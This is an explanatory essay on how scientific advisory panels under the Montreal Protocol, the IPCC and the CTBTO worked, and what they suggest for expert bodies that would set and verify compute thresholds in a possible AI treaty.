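# Scientific Advisory Panels in Treaties as Models for Judging AI Safety

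## What scientific panels do for treaties

A scientific advisory panel is a standing group of experts that reports its findings to the governments making decisions under a treaty or a similar international process. Governments have relied on such panels for decades, mostly in environmental protection. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, panels of scientists and engineers report on the state of the ozone layer and on substitutes for those chemicals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is a looser example because permanent staff do most of its technical work, but it serves a similar purpose by helping governments that do not trust one another tell earthquakes from nuclear explosions.

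People who want a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to look at the scientific panels in existing treaties as precedents, because an AI treaty would depend on technical judgment at least as much as those treaties do.

### Why signing a treaty does not settle the science

Negotiators write a treaty with the knowledge they have at the time. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) first required each country to hold its consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to its 1986 level. The same article now also requires cuts to 25 per cent of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, with later dates for developing countries. Governments revised the treaty at eight meetings between 1990 and 2018.

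A limit can also become outdated because consumption is calculated using scientific estimates that may change. A country's consumption of a controlled substance is its production plus imports minus exports, weighted by the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is its destructive power relative to a reference gas, CFC-11. For example, a country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) has a calculated level of 1,000 + 400 = 1,400. If chemists later conclude that 0.8 is wrong, the country moves closer to or further from its limit even if its production and trade stay the same. The drafters anticipated this and gave governments the power to revise both the potentials and the limits on the basis of scientific assessments.

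Scientific panels also help with distrust, since each government suspects other governments' experts of finding what suits their employer. A joint panel gives negotiators one set of facts to argue from, though only if they believe it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that this is hard to achieve. Governments accept findings from bodies that respond to their priorities and reflect their circumstances, but scientists produce credible findings when governments leave them alone. Too much government involvement ruins the science, and complete isolation produces reports that ministers can't use, so a panel has to keep rebalancing the two for as long as it exists.

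### Parties, ratification and thresholds

A party is a state that has accepted a treaty's obligations. Signing is usually not enough; the state must also express its "consent to be bound", most often by ratification, a formal act that in many countries follows a vote in parliament. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect, according to the UN Treaty Section's *Treaty Handbook*. Each treaty sets its own condition for entering into force, such as a date or a required number of ratifications. The nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it first and several have not.

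Changing a treaty is slow because an amendment needs the same formalities as the original text, as the *Treaty Handbook* explains, so governments have to ratify again. That delay may be tolerable for a clause on principles, but not for a number that new research makes outdated every few years. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, that lets the parties change the limits on substances they already control and bind every party without a new round of ratification.

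The parties take such decisions at a meeting of the parties, a regular gathering at which each has a vote. Between meetings, the treaty's permanent staff, called the secretariat, keeps the records and circulates papers. For instance, it must get any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. A secretariat that also collects and processes measurements, like the one in Vienna, is usually called a technical secretariat. Much of the technical argument concerns thresholds, which are measured levels above which the parties must report, restrict or stop an activity.

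Some treaties schedule scientific reviews in advance, including the Montreal Protocol, for which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides the secretariat. Article 6, as printed in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires the parties to assess their control measures beginning in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter. Because the treaty sets this schedule, no government has to persuade the others that a review is due.

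### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

"Expert advice" covers at least four kinds of work. Asthma inhalers, which once used CFCs to propel the drug, illustrate the differences well.

*Assessing evidence* means reviewing what research and measurement have established and stating how certain those findings are. For example, experts might assess how much ozone a tonne of CFC destroys and how long the gas stays in the atmosphere. In a good assessment, experts often say they are unsure.

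*Proposing a limit* means recommending a number and a date, such as no CFC consumption after 1996. Choosing the number takes more than chemistry, because somebody has to weigh skin cancers against the cost of new refrigerators and decide how much risk is acceptable while substitutes come to market.

*Judging an individual application* is closer to what a licensing office does. For example, when a government asks to keep producing a certain tonnage of CFCs for inhalers, the experts examine whether another propellant works, whether the quantity is reasonable, and how long the need will last. People from the industry concerned often know the most about these questions, but they also have the most to gain from the decision.

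*Finding a breach*, also called a compliance judgment, means concluding that a state has failed to meet its treaty obligations. The conclusion draws on measurements, but it is legal and political because it requires interpreting the treaty, it means accusing a government, and it may lead to penalties. Unlike an assessment, it cannot be given as a range of probabilities.

A body that does one of these jobs well may be quite unfit for another, and the existing treaties distribute them in different ways.

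The Montreal Protocol's panels do the most. They assess the evidence on the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available technology. When the parties consider tighter limits, the panels set out options and what each would achieve. This comes close to proposing a limit, although a party makes the formal proposal. The technology panel and its committees also assess applications for exemptions and make recommendations to the meeting of the parties, which decides. A separate committee of government representatives considers breaches and reports to the same meeting.

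At the CTBTO, the technical secretariat assesses evidence about individual events. It gathers signals from a worldwide network of stations, works out where and when each event happened, and applies agreed criteria to set aside those that look natural or non-nuclear. It proposes no limits, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and it considers no exemptions. The member states judge whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test and therefore a breach.

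The IPCC assesses evidence, but it does not tell governments which temperature limit to adopt or check whether they keep their promises. Experts weigh the research and write the reports, while governments help to frame the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. Each cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988, four years before governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and it still answers to its own assembly of member governments rather than to the convention's parties.

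In all three cases, governments have kept the power to decide whether a country has breached the treaty. None of the three is a model for a scientific panel on AI that declares a country in violation.

### What a treaty on AI would ask of experts

Most proposals for AI treaties concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train such a model by using a large computer to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a vast body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴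 FLOP. Treaty drafters are drawn to training compute because an inspector can estimate it from the chips a developer used and how long they ran, but it is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, as far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, and some researchers want governments to prohibit work towards it while still allowing narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans or predict the shapes of proteins. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft of such a treaty, which Scher wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above a large amount of compute and has an international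 agency monitor medium-sized ones. In one version, people may keep using existing models and running small experiments. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because AI progress comes from both chips and algorithms and would continue if only one of them were restricted.

The case for stopping AI development early is that nobody knows where the danger point is. Scher compares it to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. That is a reasonable argument for stopping early, but it makes a threshold hard to set, because somebody must still write a number into the treaty and the experts advising on it would have no known danger point to base it on.

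Setting and revising that number would be the most visible task. As algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same compute, so a limit that was cautious in one year may be lax two years later. A less obvious task would be setting conversion factors. Scher's draft sets its threshold for controlled hardware at about eight "H100 equivalents". The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and eight of them cost $200,000 to $300,000 at the time. Some technical body would have to decide how many H100s each new chip is worth. That figure would play the same role as the ozone-depleting potential, and chip makers would have a strong interest in how it was set.

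Experts would next have to judge individual cases. A company that wants to train a large model for drug discovery will describe it as narrow, and experts would need to judge whether it could do much more than design drugs. The agency monitoring medium-sized training runs would want to know whether capabilities are rising and why. If one government accuses another of hiding a data centre, inspectors might go in under the draft's provision for inspections on demand, and they would need help telling a banned training run from the ordinary use of finished models. Scher concedes that the methods for making that distinction are at an early stage, and that verifying the ban on research looks hard.

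The permission to keep using existing models is also conditional. Scher proposed it in August 2025, when, to Scher's knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, and said the line would have to move if somebody did. A treaty would need a body that rival governments and rival companies both trust to judge from the evidence whether that has now happened.

That belief will be harder to earn than it was for ozone. Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol with the $4 trillion stock-market value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The ratio means little, because one figure is a yearly market and the other is a company's share value, but AI clearly has more money at stake. Private companies also build most advanced AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, so the firms that a treaty would restrain hold much of the evidence.

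### The calls of November 2026

No such treaty is under negotiation, but heads of government and the United Nations have begun to ask for parts of one. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". His proposed elements include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, as allAfrica (2026) reported from the UN's news service. He wanted countries to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and to share information about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to continue the effort.

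Guterres had come close to the threshold question in September, when he called for a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems need stronger safeguards. He also warned that isolated pauses which nobody can verify will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The day after Bridgetown, he told the Security Council that the UN's new scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He said governments still have to build agreed methods for verifying risks and the oversight to back them.

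Britain followed within a week. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may be approaching the point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

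The guardrail on independent experts goes further than anything the IPCC does, because it has outsiders examine particular companies rather than review published research. It is still undecided what authority those experts would have, who would choose them, and which countries would join. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China to take part.

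## How the ozone panels' assessments changed binding limits

The Montreal Protocol has an unusually short route from an expert report to a binding limit. Scientists report on a fixed schedule, governments may tighten the limits in response, and the new limits bind every party, including any that opposed them. Governments first used this procedure in June 1990, when they agreed to end their consumption of CFCs rather than halve it, as they had agreed in September 1987.

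### From a report to a binding limit

*Article 6*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, makes the parties, rather than the scientists, responsible for assessing the control measures. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they examine. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions through the secretariat.

In practice the panels are permanent. UNEP started four of them in 1988, one each on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the parties approved them at their first meeting in 1989, according to the secretariat's history in *Assessment Panels*. The technology and economics panels later merged, leaving three. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel assesses how the extra ultraviolet light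 affects people, crops and sea life. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on substitutes, including whether they work and what they cost. Delegates need all three to see what a limit would achieve. For instance, an early working paper from the Ozone Secretariat estimated that a 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause about 3 per cent more non-melanoma skin cancer.

For the first round, the scientists' report was due ten months before the parties' second meeting, in London. A working group of the parties was to combine it with the other panels' reports and to draft recommendations. The Ozone Secretariat would send the result to governments at least eight months before the meeting, so that they had time to study the evidence before negotiating.

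The scientists now take much longer than the year the treaty mentions. The timetable for the 2026 assessment, published by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), schedules responses to comments on the first drafts for late 2025, second drafts for January 2026 and an external review for April. Authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. The authors and reviewers met in Geneva for five days in July to go through the executive summary. Scientists settle that text themselves, without the line-by-line government approval that an IPCC summary needs.

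After the panels report, Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adjust the ozone-depleting potentials, the global warming potentials that the treaty uses for some gases, and the limits on production and consumption. Under the article, the parties "may" make these changes "based on the assessments", so a panel cannot force a decision.

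The parties must first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. If 150 parties voted, 110 of them Article 5 countries, those countries could supply the required 100 votes alone, but the adjustment would still fail unless at least 21 of the other 40 parties supported it.

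The 1987 rule required the support of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large consumers could block any change. The London amendment replaced it with the two separate majorities, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text. Developing countries used few CFCs at the time, and the new rule gave them a veto they had lacked. The parties have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus, but the rule still matters because a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

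### Why an adjustment needs no ratification

By ratifying Article 2(9), a country agrees in advance that a qualified majority can adjust certain numbers in the treaty, and that each adjustment will bind every party without separate ratification. Some treaties let a state opt out of such changes by lodging an objection, but under this one a government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty.

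That advance consent covers only substances already on the treaty's lists. Under Article 2(10), adding a substance requires an amendment, following the procedure in the Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework agreement to which the Protocol belongs. Because a new substance creates a new obligation, possibly for an industry that nobody had in mind when a parliament approved the original text, an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

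The London meeting used both procedures, and adjustment was faster. The adjustments to the limits on CFCs and halons entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform (two chlorinated solvents), needed 20 ratifications and took effect in August 1992, at first only for the countries that had ratified it.

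Later adjustments became binding about as quickly. The parties adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date on which most of it would bind all parties. The delay is the time the UN takes to notify governments plus a fixed six months after that.

This is probably the most useful part of the design for an AI treaty. Negotiators could agree in advance that a qualified majority may change a compute threshold after an expert review. But they would have to decide at the outset what kinds of things the majority may change, and adding an unlisted activity would still require a new round of ratification.

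### Ozone depletion potential

The limits apply to tonnes weighted by each gas's ozone depletion potential, which is the amount of ozone a given mass of the gas destroys relative to the same mass of CFC-11. Each group of substances has its own weighted total.

The treaty's annex lists an ozone-depleting potential, per unit mass, of 10 for halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, and 0.055 for HCFC-22, a refrigerant. HCFC-22 is one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which manufacturers adopted as early substitutes for CFCs.

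- 100 tonnes of halon-1301 × 10 = 1,000 weighted tonnes
- 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 × 0.055 = 5.5 weighted tonnes

A tonne of the halon counts about 180 times as much as a tonne of HCFC-22. Halons contain bromine, and an atom of bromine destroys far more ozone than an atom of chlorine. HCFC-22 contains hydrogen, which makes it more reactive in the lower atmosphere, so most of it breaks down before reaching the ozone layer.

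A small change to a limit can amount to a large tonnage of a gas with a low ozone-depletion weight. An industrialised country's cap on HCFCs was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that the parties lowered this percentage from 3.1 to 2.8 in 1995. A country that had consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989 lost 30 weighted tonnes of its annual allowance. If it used only HCFC-22, which has a weight of 0.055, it lost about 545 actual tonnes a year.

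Assessments published after the parties adopted the weights put halon-1301 at 15 or more and HCFC-22 nearer 0.04, but the parties have not changed either figure in the treaty. The error for halons hardly matters now that their limit is zero. Errors matter more for HCFCs, because countries used different mixtures of these gases under a single cap, and new weights would have helped some countries and hurt others. Governments may reasonably prefer to keep a slightly wrong number that everybody has planned around. They would be tempted to do the same with a table of conversion factors for AI chips, but chips change quickly, so that table would go out of date sooner.

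### From half to zero

The original treaty text, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, limited CFC production and consumption to 50 per cent of their 1986 levels from mid-1998, but let the parties cancel that step by a large majority. Governments that wanted deeper cuts and governments that wanted a freeze agreed on the 50 per cent limit as a compromise, before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

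Two findings soon weakened the case for the limits agreed in the Montreal Protocol. Aircraft flights over Antarctica in the weeks around its signing gathered strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in the industrialised world live. The panel found a fall of 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for natural variation.

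Scientists compared possible treaties using scenarios of chlorine loading, the total amount of chlorine that various gases carry into the stratosphere, in parts per billion. To build a scenario, a modeller takes a production schedule, estimates how much gas will leak each year from factories and from existing refrigerators and foams, works out how long each gas survives, and adds up the chlorine. The method was useful to negotiators because it skips the hardest step, predicting the ozone loss itself. Two delegations could disagree about how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy and still agree about which schedule produced less chlorine.

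Halving emissions would not have stopped CFC-12 from building up in the atmosphere. The gas survives for about a century, so roughly 1 per cent of it breaks down each year. In round numbers close to those of the late 1980s, the air held about 8,000 gigagrams of CFC-12 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes), so about 80 gigagrams broke down each year while people released about 400. Halving emissions to 200 would still have added 120 gigagrams a year. Holding the concentration steady required a cut of around 80 per cent, and lowering it required a larger cut.

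The panel's first report, *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), considered all the gases together. It put chlorine at about 3 parts per billion and projected that the level would at least double over the following century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. The ozone hole had appeared when chlorine was at around 2 parts per billion. The scientists wrote that to return to that level, governments would need to eliminate CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and take care over HCFCs.

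The parties did most of that in London in 1990. They went further in Copenhagen in November 1992. By then the panels' next reports, from late 1991, had found ozone loss over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13* records the parties' thanks for those reports and their request that the technology panel report every year from then on. The Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

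The main limits for industrialised countries changed as follows.

| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 50% cut from 1998 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 1996 |
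| HCFCs | No limit | Reporting only | Cap from 1996, zero from 2030 |

The parties changed the limits in the first two rows by adjustment. They added the other substances to the treaty by amendment, and could then tighten the limits on those by adjustment too. They did this for HCFCs in 2007, bringing the main phase-out in industrialised countries forward by ten years to 2020.

### Did the science cause the cuts?

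The sequence of reports and decisions suggests that the panels' assessments led governments to change the treaty's limits. The London and Copenhagen decisions both cite the assessments, and Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, gives scientists a leading role in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). But a decision can cite a report that had little influence on it, and in a credible rival account, governments acted when chemical companies stopped objecting.

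James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that commercial interest could explain DuPont's support for the treaty without any change in its views on the ozone layer. The American company produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, a cheap commodity with modest profits. Substitutes would cost more and be hard for smaller rivals to make, but nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In their account, a global ban would create the market, and it suited DuPont better than an American law that didn't bind its foreign competitors.

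Governments had their own reasons to limit CFCs. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites a US government estimate that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had reduced CFC emissions before the treaty required them to, in a pattern that national self-interest could explain, and suggested that the original agreement was largely symbolic.

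These arguments are good, but they fit the 1987 treaty better than the later phase-outs. Modest early cuts were easy, since companies could stop putting CFCs in spray cans at little cost. Getting to zero meant replacing CFCs in refrigerators, insulation and electronics cleaning, where there was often no proven substitute in 1987. The trillions in benefits in Sunstein's figures also come from estimates of how CFCs affect ozone and how ozone loss affects skin cancer, so a government that acted on those figures out of pure self-interest was still acting on a scientific assessment.

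DuPont's conduct in March 1988 is the best single piece of evidence. Three US senators had asked the company to stop making CFCs, and on 4 March its chairman replied that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Its commercial position cannot have changed much in those three weeks, but the evidence had. DuPont was able to make this commitment because it had restarted its research on substitutes in 1986, when regulation began to look likely. Without that work, it might well haveKept disputing the need for cuts after the report.

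However, the Ozone Trends Panel was not a treaty panel, and the treaty's own panels can't have caused the decision to phase out CFCs, though they sometimes get credit for it. The European Community came out for a full phase-out in March 1989, and governments meeting in Helsinki that May declared that they would end CFC production by 2000 at the latest. The panels delivered their first reports later that year. They probably did shape related decisions, including the phase-out dates and the addition of methyl chloroform, which the 1987 negotiators had left out.

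Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology panel most of the credit for how quickly the limits were later tightened. Engineers from the industries that used CFCs met to compare what they had tried and often found that they could switch sooner than their own trade associations had said. Each report made a tighter limit look feasible, and the tighter limit gave companies a reason to look for the next substitute.

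Methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers used on soil, went through the same scientific panel and voting rule as CFCs, but farmers had no single replacement that worked as well. Industrialised countries did not phase it out until 2005, and exemptions continued after that. If authoritative science were enough, its phase-out should have followed that of CFCs more closely. Most likely, scientific findings made governments want to phase out these chemicals, and the available substitutes determined how fast they did so.

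The ozone case is less encouraging for AI than the usual account suggests. A company that stopped making CFCs could sell another refrigerant, but it is much less clear what a developer of frontier models would sell instead.

### How outsiders found the missing CFC-11

By 2010 the phase-out covered developing countries as well, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but emissions should have fallen each year as those leaks shrank. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) showed that emissions had risen instead.

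Montzka's team used air samples from remote stations around the world and the same kind of bookkeeping as before. To illustrate with round numbers, if 100 gigagrams of a gas break down each year, the total in the atmosphere should fall by 100 when nobody releases any. If it falls by only 45, people must be releasing 55. If the fall then slows to 30, emissions must have risen to 70. The team found that the concentration of CFC-11 fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and about half as fast afterwards. A simple model put the rise in emissions at 13 gigagrams a year, give or take 5, or about 25 per cent.

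The slower decline could have had a cause other than new emissions, such as a change in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. Using three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, the researchers found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Two other signs pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if someone were releasing the gas in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants. The researchers concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

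Remote stations can measure a global total but are poor at locating a source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the suspected region, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there measure the air many times a day, so they record brief spikes when the wind blows from an industrial area. Four teams used weather models to trace the polluted air back to its origin. CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

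That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from China or elsewhere. Nobody could tell which, because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

Atmospheric data cannot identify a factory or its customers, but in July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China's government began inspecting factories. The parties met in Quito in November, where the Scientific Assessment Panel presented its 2018 report. The parties asked the scientific and technology panels for more information on the source of the emissions but did not declare China in breach.

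Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 gigagrams, about the level before the rise. A companion study by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, using data from the Gosan and Hateruma stations, found that emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10 gigagrams a year from their 2014–2017 level. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though neither study could measure how much each contributed to the drop.

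Research groups with their own long-running instruments made the discovery, and the treaty's panels gave it standing among governments. The treaty's science therefore deserves only part of the credit it often gets. The first paper appeared about six years after the extra emissions began. Detection depended on the gas spreading across borders, which let stations in Korea, Japan and Hawaii measure it without anyone's permission. A secret AI training run, by contrast, would give outsiders much less to measure.

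### The 2026 assessment

The latest complete assessment, the tenth, from 2022, projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The scientific panel has already published the 55-page executive summary of the eleventh, and the full report is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Besides the usual update on ozone and the controlled gases, the new assessment examines how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect the ozone layer. No government does this at scale, so the panel has to judge any harm in advance.

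The 2026 Antarctic season showed why governments need someone to tell them whether a large ozone hole reflects a failing treaty or one year's weather. The hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the continent. A NASA researcher estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

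The treaty's definition of production creates a more serious problem. It excludes controlled gas that factories use entirely as feedstock, the raw material for another chemical. That made sense if almost none of it escaped. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that scientists now estimate that losses are typically 3.6 per cent of production, compared with 0.5 per cent in the standard scenario, and that feedstock use has been rising. If that continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later than expected (range 6 to 11). The adjustment procedure covers ozone-depleting potentials and limits but not definitions, so counting feedstock as production would probably require an amendment.

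The parties also face a problem much like CFC-11. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the air contains more of it than countries' reports can explain. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for further analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, mainly in the global South, where a source like the one in Shandong could still go unnoticed. They could not agree on terms for the host countries and adopted no decision.

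## Industry experts and exemption requests under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol lets governments request exemptions for users who want more time to give up a controlled substance, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties on each request. Many of the panel's experts come from industries that want the exemptions or sell the substitutes. This arrangement was most strained over methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that industrialised countries had agreed to phase out by 2005.

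### Who sits on the panel

TEAP has about 20 members. Its technical options committees (TOCs) do most of the detailed work. Each has about 20 members and a speciality such as refrigeration, fire suppression or methyl bromide. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, governments nominate the panel's members and the meeting of the parties appoints them for terms of up to four years. A committee's co-chairs appoint its other members after consulting the panel. Nobody who currently represents a government under the Protocol may join, and members serve as individuals and take no instructions from their employers. They meet without observers and agree their reports by consensus, recording any minority views.

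Those employers often have a stake in the subject. The Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* lists a co-chair who is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer of HCFCs and several families of replacement gases. A co-chair of the fire committee works for Collins Aerospace, according to the Secretariat's *Fire Suppression TOC Members*, and aircraft are among the last places where halon extinguishers are used. The Secretariat's *TEAP Members* shows that one of TEAP's co-chairs in 2025 worked full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

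The panel needs industry experts because published research seldom settles whether a substitute works in practice. A chemist can show that a fumigant kills a fungus in a dish, but growers and fumigators know whether it works in cold, wet soil and how long they must wait before planting. In March 2004 the parties ordered a review of the methyl bromide committee and wanted some of its members to have "practical and first-hand experience", particularly in replacing methyl bromide.

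For that review, UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) listed all 39 members and their employers. Two worked for fumigation companies and one for a Japanese fumigation association. Another seven were consultants, whose clients it did not name. Twenty-one worked for government institutes, ministries or agencies. Eight members were American, and five of them worked for the EPA or the US Department of Agriculture when the United States was the largest applicant for exemptions.

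Money also affects who can serve. In 2004 the treaty's trust fund paid about $5,000 per meeting for each member from a developing country to attend, but members from rich countries normally relied on their governments, organisations or companies for funding. Almost no members were paid for their time. Independent experts from rich countries were at a disadvantage because they had no employer to cover their travel.

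### Essential uses and critical uses

For CFCs and most other controlled substances, a government applies for an essential-use exemption. It must show that the use is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and that no acceptable alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the main case for years. Smaller cases included China's laboratory exemption for 2018, recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/5*.

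Methyl bromide has its own category, the critical-use exemption, with a looser test. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* sets out the criteria:

- Losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption".
- The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local circumstances.
- The user has taken all feasible steps to minimise use and emissions.
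- Existing stocks cannot supply enough of the gas.
- The country is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them through regulation.

TEAP reviews every criterion except market disruption, which the applicant government determines for itself.

The term "economically feasible" caused the most trouble. In 2003 governments considered a cut-off of $24 per kilogram of ozone-depleting potential, which came to $14.40 for each kilogram of methyl bromide a grower gave up, because the gas has a potential of 0.6. They could not agree on the number or the approach, so they decided that a government relying on economic arguments must describe its own method. They asked TEAP to assess the claim using that method, which meant that applicants helped set the standard for their own requests. Governments hoped this would encourage a common approach later. PAN North America, which campaigns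 against pesticides, had argued that considering economic difficulties at all would allow more use of methyl bromide.

### The American request for 2006

In the United States, growers, millers and other users apply to the EPA for exemptions. The government reviews their applications and sends a national nomination to the Ozone Secretariat. Each round takes up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, because the agency must also write a domestic rule after the parties decide.

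The secretariat forwards a nomination to the methyl bromide committee, which assesses each use separately. For a soil treatment, the committee asks whether an alternative would control pests well enough for the crop to keep meeting market standards and remain profitable. It also applies standard assumptions about doses and the plastic films that keep the gas in the soil. If a grower requests 10 tonnes for land that needs only 7 at the standard dose, the committee can recommend 7. When information is missing, it reports that it is "unable to assess" the request and sends questions to the government. TEAP reviews the results, a working group of the parties discusses them, and the committee prepares final figures for the meeting of the parties.

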